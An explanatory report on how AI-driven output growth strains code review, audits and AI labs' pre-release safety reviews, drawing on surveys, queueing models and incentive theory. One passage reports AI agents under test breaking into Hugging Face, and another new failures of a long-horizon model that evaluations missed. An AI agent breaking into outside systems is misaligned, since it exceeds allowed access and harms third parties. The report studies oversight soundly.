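# Throughput pressure from AI tools and the rigor of safety review

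## What is throughput pressure, and what makes a review rigorous?

Throughput pressure is pressure to produce or approve more items in the same time. The items can be code changes, scientific papers, company accounts or safety evaluations, and the pressure can come from a manager's target, a rival, a deadline or a growing queue. A developer at a large software company, interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), could have spent "8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews" because AI-written changes were so big and came in so fast. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the load on each reviewer doubled at a smaller company that had set out to double its output.

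Throughput is the number of finished items a person or organization produces in a given time. Verification capacity is how much checking the organization's people and tools can do in that time. When throughput grows and verification capacity does not, the queue gets longer or each item gets less checking. Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at the large company, where the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Of those who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with the volume had become harder since, and 22% said the opposite. Only 9% of the developers invited took part, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole company.

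The stakes are highest in safety review, where reviewers decide whether something is safe enough to proceed and have some power to delay or stop it. AI laboratories do this before they release a model. They would need much more of it for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research on making AI systems behave as intended.

### How four kinds of review work

In code review, a programmer submits a proposed change to shared code, called a pull request, and one or more colleagues examine it before anyone merges it. The author or a software tool picks the reviewers. They read the changed lines, attach comments and wait for revisions, then accept or reject the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists other aims besides finding defects: passing on knowledge, training newcomers, keeping the team aware of what is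 changing, and governance. Many teams set up their tools to block a merge until a colleague approves it, but others leave this to custom.

In scientific peer review, an editor screens a manuscript and sends it to a few researchers in the same field, who are usually unpaid and often anonymous. These reviewers judge whether the methods support the conclusions and whether the work is new, but they rarely rerun the analysis or go through the raw data. The editor then decides whether to publish the paper, based partly on their recommendations. Rejection more often delays a paper than stops it, because the authors can submit it to another journal or post it online.

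In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, which means an error large enough to sway people who rely on them. The auditors cannot check every transaction, so they test samples, confirm balances with banks and customers, and put more work into the accounts where they think errors are most likely. If the company will not correct an error, they can publish a qualified or adverse opinion, or resign. They cannot close the business, but a listed company without a clean opinion soon has trouble with investors and regulators. The persistent concern about this arrangement is that the company being audited pays the auditors.

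An AI lab's pre-release review tests a new model for dangerous abilities and judges the safeguards around it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, lists features that labs' published policies share, including set times for testing, conditions for halting development, and some form of oversight. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, staff run automated tests for abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as tests by human experts who try to draw out dangerous behavior. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group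 then judges the planned safeguards and recommends release, further testing, or stronger safeguards.

Under OpenAI's framework, the group cannot veto or "filibuster" a decision. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A safety committee of the board can reverse that decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI.

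Outsiders also do some of the checking. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4 (*Strengthening safety with external testing*), and in November 2026 it announced that assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Much of this remains at OpenAI's discretion. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, the company says only that it "may" seek the input of outside experts. The status of its internal preparedness team is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

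Safety review also no longer happens only at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a lab should have to document safety before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because it is harder to make a rigorous safety argument for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

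### Five parts of rigor

Five properties of a review give "rigorous" a more definite meaning, and researchers can measure each at least roughly. Otherwise, the word often just means that people trust the review.

| Part | Definition | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of items that receive any review, counted separately for human and automated review | Share of pull requests with a review by someone other than the author |
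| Depth | How closely a reviewer examines an item | Time spent; comments per thousand lines; share of silent approvals, which carry no written comment |
| Detection rate | The share of the errors present that the review finds | Errors planted on purpose; errors that surface later |
| Independence | The distance between the checker and the producer | Who wrote the item, who pays the checker, who reports to whom |
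| Power to delay or stop | What happens to an item when the checker objects | Formal rules; number of delays and refusals |

Measures of review coverage and depth are easy to collect but can be easily misread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research. It counted a pull request as covered if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it, and it measured depth by human comments per thousand changed lines, counting at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one request. Coverage was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for other changes, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor.

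Detection rate matters most but is the hardest to observe, because nobody knows how many errors an item contained before review. An organization can plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, or it can count escaped errors, which pass review and reach use, publication or deployment. The count of escaped errors always comes late and is probably too low.

Reviews can lose depth while coverage holds steady. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Asked about changes they had wanted to review that went in without their review, 19% said this now happened more often and 14% said less often, a difference too small to count as a change. These figures rely on developers' recollections rather than logs, but they suggest that a manager at that company who tracked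 only coverage could easily have missed the loss of depth.

The reverse also occurs. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review at all. But people who did review AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than on human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). So depth can rise on the items that get attention while coverage is poor. (More rounds could also just mean that the code needed more repair.)

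The clearest case of a gap in detection involves a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company ran its usual pre-deployment evaluations on the model before allowing limited internal use. Staff then saw new kinds of failure that the evaluations had not caught. OpenAI had done the review and could still halt use of the model, which it did by pausing access, but it had no test for failures that nobody had seen before.

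Review can become less independent without any fall in coverage. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of pull requests by AI agents, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. The developer's review of an agent's work counts as independent only if the agent is considered the author. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice of definition alone determines whether the rate of independent review is higher or lower for agents' work than for human work.

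A review can also detect a problem without stopping anything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's own disclosures, recounts that on June 27 the company's responders had already traced suspicious behavior by agents to the test but saw no need to halt it. The responders may well have had the authority to stop the test, so formal power is a poor guide to rigor unless someone also records how often people use it. OpenAI did use that power the next month, when it paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

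### Volume, targets and time

People discussing throughput pressure often conflate three changes: more items arrive, management sets higher targets, and reviewers get less time for each item. Any of these can happen without the others.

The volume of work to review can rise even when no one has set a target. Volunteers who maintain open-source software, for example, receive AI-written contributions from strangers without any manager asking for more. Where targets exist, they apply to the people who write changes and affect reviewers indirectly. One developer told Newman and colleagues of a need "to merge 3 PRs a week", and interviewees thought numbers like this might count for more in performance reviews than careful checking. Developers meet such a target by finishing their own changes and get no credit toward it for reading other people's.

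Time per item can shrink even when volume is flat, as when a lab gives its testers fewer days with each model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In code review, nobody usually sets a time limit, so the pressure is more diffuse. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of developers felt pressure to review faster more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% less often. Interviewees attributed the pressure to the queue, team culture, not wanting to hold up colleagues, and code authors who, as one put it, "want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers may also be cutting some of the time themselves, since 53% said they had less patience and focus for review than before.

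The right remedy depends on the kind of pressure. Limiting submissions can help a maintainer who receives too many, where a lower target would not, but it doesn't help a safety tester with a fixed launch date.

### From faster output to escaped errors

The worry about AI tools and safety review is a chain of four claims:

1. AI raises output faster than verification capacity.
2. Organizations turn the gain into higher expectations.
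3. Checking per item falls.
4. More serious errors escape.

Here "more serious errors" means a larger number of serious errors, not that the typical error is more severe. Each link can hold or fail separately, so each needs its own evidence.

The first link fails if AI increases verification capacity as quickly as it increases output. The obvious way to do that is automated review, in which software or an AI system does the checking. Newman and colleagues found that 82% of the developers they surveyed had already used AI for review. Those who had used it did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, though this may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

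An organization breaks the second link if it lets staff keep the time they save or spend it on checking. The third link could still weaken checking, because a long queue can make staff check less thoroughly even if nobody's expectations change.

There is direct evidence that checking per item does not have to fall. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the baseline for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. They also cite a study in which individual reviewers grew laxer over time, approving more and commenting less, so the direction is not settled.

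The fourth link is partly arithmetic. Suppose that an organization produces *N* items with an average of *e* serious errors each, that review covers a share *c* of the items, and that it detects a share *d* of the errors in the items it covers. If reviewed and unreviewed items are equally faulty and authors fix whatever reviewers find, the number of escaped errors is

*E* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*).

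Suppose there are 1,000 changes with one serious error per hundred, and review has 90% coverage and a 50% detection rate. On average, 5.5 of the ten errors escape. If the number of changes doubles and the rates stay the same, 11 escape, even though each change gets the same check as before. If hurried reviewers then detect only 30%, 14.6 escape. If AI-written changes also contain half as many serious errors per change, that falls to 7.3, or to 5.5 at the old detection rate.

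Escaped errors can therefore increase even when reviewers check as much as before, and a decline in checking may have little visible effect. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues found that silent approvals became more common while developers reverted changes at the same rate. The lost checking may have been catching very little, or errors may have gone unnoticed so far, since developers revert a change only after somebody sees what is wrong with it.

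## Why might faster production lead to weaker checking?

Tools that help people write faster do not automatically give reviewers more time to check the work. Suppose a team's reviewers have 50 hours a week for review and receive 80 changes, each of which takes 30 minutes to check. The work fills 40 hours. The team's developers then adopt AI tools and submit 160 changes a week. At the old pace, these need 80 hours of review, 30 more than the reviewers have.

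Suppose also that one change in ten contains a serious error, and that a 30-minute review catches 60% of those errors. Before the increase, the changes contained an average of eight serious errors a week, and reviewers missed 3.2 of them. The team can now respond in six ways, or combine them.

| Response | Effect on the work | Serious errors that escape each week |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | The backlog grows by 30 hours of work (60 changes) every week | 4, with 6 more added to the backlog |
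| Review everything faster | Each change gets under 19 minutes | 6.4 if reviewers still catch 60%, otherwise more |
| Skip some reviews | 60 changes go in unreviewed | 10 |
| Add reviewers | The team finds 30 more hours a week | 6.4 |
| Automate part of the review | Tools save 30 hours of human time | 6.4 if people and tools together still catch 60% |
| Refuse work | The team turns away 60 changes | 4 |

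If the team skips 60 reviews, all six errors in those changes escape, along with four of the ten in the changes that reviewers do read. To get back to 3.2 escaped errors while accepting all 160 changes, reviewers would have to catch 80% of the errors. Without extra help, they would have less than two-thirds of the time they used to spend on each change.

Whether it is better to rush every review or skip some depends on how quickly a reviewer finds errors. Rushing lets fewer errors through if a 19-minute review catches more than 37.5% of them, the share it would catch if detection were proportional to time. If most errors are obvious in the first few minutes, a quick look at every change is better. If a reviewer needs the first quarter of an hour to work out what a change does, as may happen, it is better to review fewer changes properly. Subtle errors in unfamiliar code are probably closer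 to the second case.

The team can also choose which reviews to skip. If it can find 60 changes to skip that have only half the usual error rate, 8.2 errors escape instead of ten, which is still far more than 3.2.

### Delay grows before the hours run out

Reviewers come under pressure well before they reach full capacity. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time an item spends in the system, including the review itself, is

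*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the rate at which reviewers can finish items and *λ* is the rate at which items arrive. The reviewers in the example can finish 100 changes a week. With 80 arriving, they are busy 80% of the time and a change takes a twentieth of a week, or 2.5 reviewing hours. At 90 changes the delay doubles to 5 hours, and at 95 it doubles again to 10. So output has risen by less than a fifth and the delay has quadrupled. At 160 changes the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing.

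The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution, and that the reviewers act as a single server taking changes in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a change and that the system has had time to settle. Delays are longer if changes arrive in bursts, as they may when one developer runs several AI agents at once, and shorter if review times are more uniform. The exact doubling is specific to this model, but delay climbs steeply near full capacity in most queues with random arrivals.

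The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers keep the same pace however long the queue gets. Authors complain about waiting, and a reviewer can end the complaints by reading less carefully. The delay then stays short, but more errors get through, and nobody sees them right away. A short queue may therefore mean that the team has enough reviewers or that its reviewers have started to skim.

### Rewarding what is easy to count

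Reviewers with plenty of time may also check less carefully if their employer rewards something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic model. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate *α* on the measured result. The worker divides effort between the two tasks, and how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on total effort.

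If an employer pays any bonus for the measured task, the worker moves all effort to it, because time spent on the unmeasured task earns nothing extra. Without a bonus, the worker is still willing to do a certain amount of work and does not mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for both tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage is the best contract if the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured task. Their example is a home contractor who can finish on time (easy to measure) but must also attend to detail (hard to measure).

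They also treated less extreme cases, in which the worker puts some effort into both tasks. If the measure of the first task is perfectly accurate, the best bonus rate is

*α* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly further effort on the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose a little more care in review is worth twice as much as a little more effort on merging changes, and the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is one half. Then the best bonus for merging is zero, even though merged changes are valuable and the employer can count them exactly. If doing one task makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and a larger bonus makes sense.

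A developer who must merge three pull requests a week, like the one Newman and colleagues interviewed, is close to this situation if the count affects pay or promotion. The model applies even when a team isn't overloaded, so hiring more reviewers would not fix the problem if the target stayed.

Output rewards can be harmless. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates, or pay per item produced, are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality closely. They also show that it can help to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. For a software team, this would mean dedicated reviewers on fixed pay, although the benefit would disappear if managers started counting reviews per day. Their model probably overstates the shift in effort for people who care about catching errors, because the worker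 in it has no preference between the two tasks apart from pay.

A related idea, Goodhart's law, is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. People now usually take the law to mean that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target. A developer with a target for pull requests can split one change into three and triple the count without doing more work. Targets for checking have the same weakness, since a team that must review every change can approve changes without comment, and a reviewer who must leave comments can write trivial ones. Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, however, and gives no way to calculate how much pressure a measure can take before it fails.

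### Drift, trade-offs and stretched systems

Safety researchers reached similar conclusions by studying accidents and ordinary work in industry. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, past which an error or an accident may occur. Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from the first boundary, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the second. Both pressures move work toward the third boundary through many small adjustments, each of them reasonable in its setting.

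The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traced the accident to separate decisions about ship design, cargo loads, passenger numbers, docking procedures, crew working patterns and schedules. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and organizations. Each was trying to keep costs down, and none could see how the decisions combined.

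Several layers of defense can hide this drift. When someone neglects one layer, the others usually still work, so the neglect has no visible effect. Rasmussen therefore expected such defenses to decay steadily wherever cost pressure dominates. Code review is often one such layer. The programmer relies on the reviewer to find mistakes, the reviewer relies on the automated tests, and both rely on a gradual release to limit the damage. Both can check a little less carefully for months without any sign of trouble. Rasmussen also doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, because people tend to adapt and use them up.

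His evidence came largely from accident investigations, which on their own can't show how often pressure leads to disaster. Investigators who start from a disaster will nearly always find cost pressure and neglected precautions, since most organizations have some of both. A researcher would also need to examine organizations that faced the same pressure and had no accident.

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, described the choice that people make from one task to the next. He called it the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book on the subject, quotes him as writing that when demands for productivity are high, "thoroughness is reduced until the productivity goals are met". The review lists four ways in which people deal with too much information, and reviewers with too many changes can use all of them:

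- omission, or leaving some of it unprocessed for a time, as when a reviewer skips a change;
- reduced precision, which means a shallower look at each item;
- queuing, in the hope of a quieter period later;
- filtering, or ignoring whole categories, such as changes to documentation.

People justify such choices with informal rules, and one that Hollnagel cites is that someone else will check the work later. That belief is dangerous in a review with several stages, because every reviewer can hold it at once. Hollnagel writes in *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences* that people make small trade-offs so often, and usually with such good results, that they stop noticing them. If so, surveys that ask reviewers whether they have become less thorough may understate the change.

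AeroSafety World reports that Hollnagel considered the trade-off necessary rather than a fault, because work slows down when staff follow every written procedure to the letter. This is why workers often use "work-to-rule" as a mild form of strike. People also give up efficiency when the demand for safety is high, so the principle gives no reason to expect weaker checking from faster production alone. The result depends on which demand the organization makes more strongly.

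The law of stretched systems bears most directly on new technology. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, states that "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity", so people use any improvement to work harder and faster. Woods credits earlier researchers, including Rasmussen, with noticing the pattern. He illustrates it with a passage from Cordesman and Wagner's 1996 history of the Gulf War, which describes military equipment designed to reduce operators' fatigue. Commanders used almost every such advance to ask more of the operators.

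If the law holds for review, an organization that gives reviewers a tool that halves the time needed to check a change will send them twice as many changes. Woods adds that people who cope with such demands often hide the difficulty from the system's designers, so a manager may think the tool has solved the problem. But "every system" is too strong, since fire brigades deliberately keep crews on standby and many hospitals try to hold beds free for emergencies. Woods drew the law from observational studies of demanding work, and it is better read as a common tendency, though nobody has established how common.

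### How a bank's standards eroded

Most of these theories explain little about how a temporary overload could do lasting damage. Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, studied this at a major UK bank's consumer loan center. They built a mathematical simulation of the center and fitted it to the bank's records, using statistical estimates, interviews and their own observations. It covered how staff served customers, how much overtime they worked, how managers set staffing levels, and what quality of service people aimed for.

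"Cutting Corners and Working Overtime" found that temporary increases in demand led to a permanent fall in service standards and a loss of revenue. When more work arrives than the staff can handle, they work overtime and spend less time on each customer. After a while the shorter time becomes normal, because people judge what is adequate partly by what they have done recently. Managers who plan staffing from recent figures then see no shortage and have little reason to hire. When demand falls again, staff keep to the shorter time because nobody remembers the longer one as the standard.

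Suppose reviewers in the example team get through a busy season by spending just under 19 minutes on each change, and this becomes normal. The records no longer show a shortage, because 160 changes now fit into the 50 hours the reviewers have. If the number of changes later falls back to 80, the records will show only 25 hours of work for those 50 hours, and a manager might reasonably cut the team. They would also show a large gain in productivity, whether or not the reviewers were catching as many errors as before.

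The study is stronger evidence than the accident cases because Oliva and Sterman followed an ordinary workplace and tested the mechanism against its records. However, it covers only one center in one bank, and the conclusion about permanent erosion depends partly on the simulation. Loan service also differs from safety review because a bank loses revenue when service gets worse, which gives it some warning, while a safety error that gets past review may produce no warning for years.

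### Why checking could hold up or improve

AI could also make checking stronger, for example by freeing people's time. Suppose writing a change used to take five hours and now takes two and a half. The example team had 400 hours a week for writing 80 changes and 50 for review. It could now write 160 changes in those 400 hours. If it instead moves 40 of them to review, it can write 144 changes and give each one the full 30 minutes, with the same share of review time to spare as before. When review takes much less time than writing, a team can fully review the extra output by giving up a small part of it, so a team that doesn't is making a choice.

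AI can also make each check faster. A tool might summarize a change, run tests that a person would otherwise have to write, or point the reviewer to the risky lines. If a review that used to take 30 minutes then takes 15 and catches just as much, 160 changes can be reviewed in the 40 hours that 80 used to take. This fails to the extent that the tool misses the same errors as the person using it. Easier checking also changes the incentive problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because an employer who can measure quality well can reward output without losing quality.

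The third possibility is fewer errors at the source. If AI tools cut the share of changes with a serious error from 10% to 5%, and reviewers still examine all 160 changes and catch 60% of the errors, then 3.2 errors escape, the same as before. If the team skips 60 reviews, the share would have to fall to 3.2% to keep the number of escaped errors the same. If the share fell far enough, some reduction in review would be sensible, since each hour of checking would find fewer errors and the time might be more useful elsewhere. Faster writing can also mean faster repairs, so that an escaped error causes trouble for less time, though this helps much less when a single failure does damage the team can't undo.

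Organizations often have good reason to check work carefully, because escaped errors can lose them money and damage their reputation. The disagreement is largely about how soon the harm appears and who suffers it. A company whose website breaks within minutes of a bad change will quickly learn how much review it needs. If the harm appears years later or falls on outsiders, the company benefits from faster output now and gets little feedback that its review is too weak. The argument that faster production weakens checking is therefore more convincing for rare and delayed failures than for everyday bugs.

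### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Review times and comment counts cannot settle the question. One reviewer may spend 15 minutes on a change because a good tool did the rest, and another because 40 more changes are waiting, and the two leave the same log. These observations would tell more:

| Observation | If pressure weakens checking | If AI supports checking |
|---|---|---|
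| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Falls as output rises | Stays level or rises |
| The same reviewer in busy and quiet weeks | Catches less in busy weeks | Catches about the same |
| Time saved by AI | Goes mostly into more output | Goes partly into review |
| Review time after a busy period, with the same tools | Stays short | Returns to its earlier level |
| Serious errors per change before review | Stay level or rise | Fall, if the gain is at the source |

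Comparing busy and quiet weeks is especially useful because the reviewer, the tools and the type of work can all stay the same. The comparison works best when the queue grows for a reason unrelated to the changes being reviewed, such as a colleague's leave. A rush before a launch is a poor test because changes written in a hurry may contain more errors before review.

Counts of escaped errors can also be misleading, because AI tools may find more mistakes in old code even if a team's reviews are as good as ever. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping errors by the date the change went in, then allowing the same length of time for errors to surface in each group and using the same search tools. They should also count serious errors separately, because a fall in trivial bugs could hide a rise in dangerous ones.

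Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, but only if the planted errors resemble the mistakes that now occur. A test built from typical human mistakes could show steady detection while reviewers miss errors characteristic of AI-written work. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than they would on a normal day with a long queue.

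## Do organizations raise output expectations when AI speeds up the work?

Most of the best-known public demands employers have made about AI since 2025 concern using the tools rather than producing more with them. Developers who are only required to use an AI tool can spend the time they save on checking, but they have much less time for that if their company also wants twice as many changes.

### What employers ask for

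Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a 2025 memo that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation" of everyone. He shared the memo on X (Fortune, 2025). Performance reviews would include questions about AI use, and teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. Lütke wrote that in a company growing by 20 to 40% a year, employees had to improve by at least as much "just to re-qualify". He added that, given the new tools, this no longer sounded "terribly ambitious" to him.

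The hiring rule raises expectations without setting a numerical target. If a team's work grows by 30% and it cannot hire, each member has to do 30% more. The rule can also limit review directly, because a team has to make the same case for another reviewer as for another programmer.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, was harsher. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave engineers a week to start using AI coding assistants, according to *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He made those who had not done so explain themselves on a Saturday and fired the ones without a good reason, according to *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025). Coinbase wanted AI to generate 50% of its new code by the end of September 2025, up from 33%, a goal it could meet without writing more code. In May 2026 it laid off 14% of its employees.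 Armstrong said that engineers with AI now shipped in days what used to take longer, Fortune (2026) reported. Together, the layoffs and his claim imply more output from each remaining engineer, unless the company also scaled back its plans.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Output barely changed at that point and rose only later, as developers used the AI tools more.

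Other employers set targets for the whole company and leave staff to work out what the targets mean for them. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, gives employees no credit for time saved. Bonuses depend partly on company-level results, and the executive in charge of AI adoption called the targets "almost unachievable" for staff who do not rethink their work around AI. Saving an hour therefore earns an employee nothing unless they use it for work that counts toward the targets, which may or may not include careful checking.

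*At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on software developers' well-being, describes a wider pattern of employers raising productivity expectations while cutting staff. Examples from a handful of famous technology companies can't establish that pattern, because reporters write about the employers that make the boldest announcements. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gives a more representative picture. It surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect. According to these workers, about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use in late 2024, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it. Encouragement is much milder than anything at Coinbase, but the survey predates most of the well-known mandates.

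### When employers count AI use

Some companies went on to measure how much AI each person used. In November 2025, Meta's head of people told staff that using AI to get results was now a "core expectation" and that performance reviews would assess how they did so (HR Grapevine, 2025). Two months later, Fortune (2026) described a new Meta review system that rewarded output over effort, with two reviews and two bonus payments a year. Frequent reviews favor results that appear quickly, but a missed error may take more than six months to be discovered.

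Pressure also came from colleagues. A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard of the 250 people at the company who used the most tokens, the units of text that AI models process (Fortune, April 2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Microsoft engineer who inflated their AI use because they feared being seen as using too little. That is one anecdote, but employees at Meta and Amazon gave similar accounts.

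Both companies have since backed away from such counts. In September 2026, Meta told staff that their reviews would no longer depend on how much they used AI, according to WIRED. A spokesperson said Meta had always judged people on their contributions, so the company disputes how much changed. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon's October 2026 guidelines for engineers call token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. The guidelines also tell engineers that work that does not benefit from AI is "a finding, not a failing".

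Moving away from token counts doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure to produce. The Amazon guidelines encourage managers to check whether their heaviest AI users' output has risen accordingly. Meta's new wording again emphasizes employees' impact, however they achieve it. An engineer may prefer that to a token count and still have no more time to read other people's code.

Usage targets can waste time as well. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. More people tried the assistant, but monthly counts clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. The company then revised the scheme and cut the target to 100, at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect of the change.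 Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop.

Monthly sales by the company's sales employees rose by 7% after it halved its quota for AI use. Meeting the quota may have been taking time away from selling. If so, a demand to use AI can take time away from other work, including checking, before anyone asks for more output. The study also shows that employers sometimes reduce the pressure on their staff.

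### Higher expectations without time to learn

Managers sometimes expect faster work before AI has made anyone faster. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large software company that promoted AI heavily. The developers in each pair had the same manager, job title and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, much more than the other. Over two months in spring 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5.

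Many of the developers felt that management expected more of them because they had the tools. One said that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools had made people more productive. Higher expectations often meant tighter deadlines, and developers facing a deadline went back to the methods they already knew, which left them no time to learn the tools that were supposed to save them time. Miller and colleagues named this the "productivity pressure paradox".

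A shorter deadline without a real speedup may be worse for review than a real speedup. A developer whose work takes half as long can choose to spend some of the saved time on checking. If only the deadline has changed, the developer has no saved time and has to work longer or do something less thoroughly. Miller and colleagues did not measure whether review suffered, so the effect on review is a guess.

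Their evidence comes from interviews with developers, so it shows how staff understood management's expectations rather than what managers had decided. In every pair, one developer had become a frequent user under the same manager as the other, which shows that the paradox can be escaped. Some of the developers had three to five days a semester set aside for learning, although the paradox is based on the assumption that such support is missing.

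### Taking on more without being asked

Expectations can rise even in a company that sets no targets. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) followed a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025 for their Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*. They observed people at work two days a week, tracked the company's internal communication channels, and held more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

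Staff worked faster, took on more kinds of work and spread it over more of the day. Product managers and designers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People did work that might previously have justified hiring someone. They sent prompts during lunch, in meetings, or just before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Many kept several tasks going at once.

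The faster pace then became the norm. Colleagues could see how much others were getting done, which raised expectations of speed without anyone having to announce them. Many workers felt more pressure than before they had AI. An engineer who had expected to work less said, "You just work the same amount or even more."

The staff at the bank Oliva and Sterman studied also came to treat a faster pace as normal, but they had sped up because more work arrived. At the technology company, nobody had raised a target, and many people enjoyed doing more, at least at first.

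Ranganathan and Ye describe the research as still in progress. They studied one company and had no similar company without AI tools to compare it with, so they cannot rule out that work would have intensified anyway, for example because the business was growing. They drew on direct observation as well as interviews, but claims about how busy or pressured people felt still rest on self-report.

### Work that lands on colleagues

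The engineers at that company reviewed and corrected their colleagues' AI-assisted code, coached those who were "vibe-coding" (having AI write code from plain-language instructions), and finished pull requests that others had left incomplete. Much of this happened in chat threads or quick conversations at someone's desk. Review logs would omit most of it, so a company that relied on them would underestimate how much checking its engineers were doing and overestimate how much time they had left.

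A participant in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of software developers, resented a colleague's document because reviewing it seemed to have taken longer than writing it. By September 2026, Shopify's CEO, Lütke, was complaining of the same problem. *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports his description of staff sending each other AI-written emails and code that they had not properly read, leaving colleagues to find the problems. Lütke's 2025 memo had asked everyone to use AI by reflex, so company policy may have contributed.

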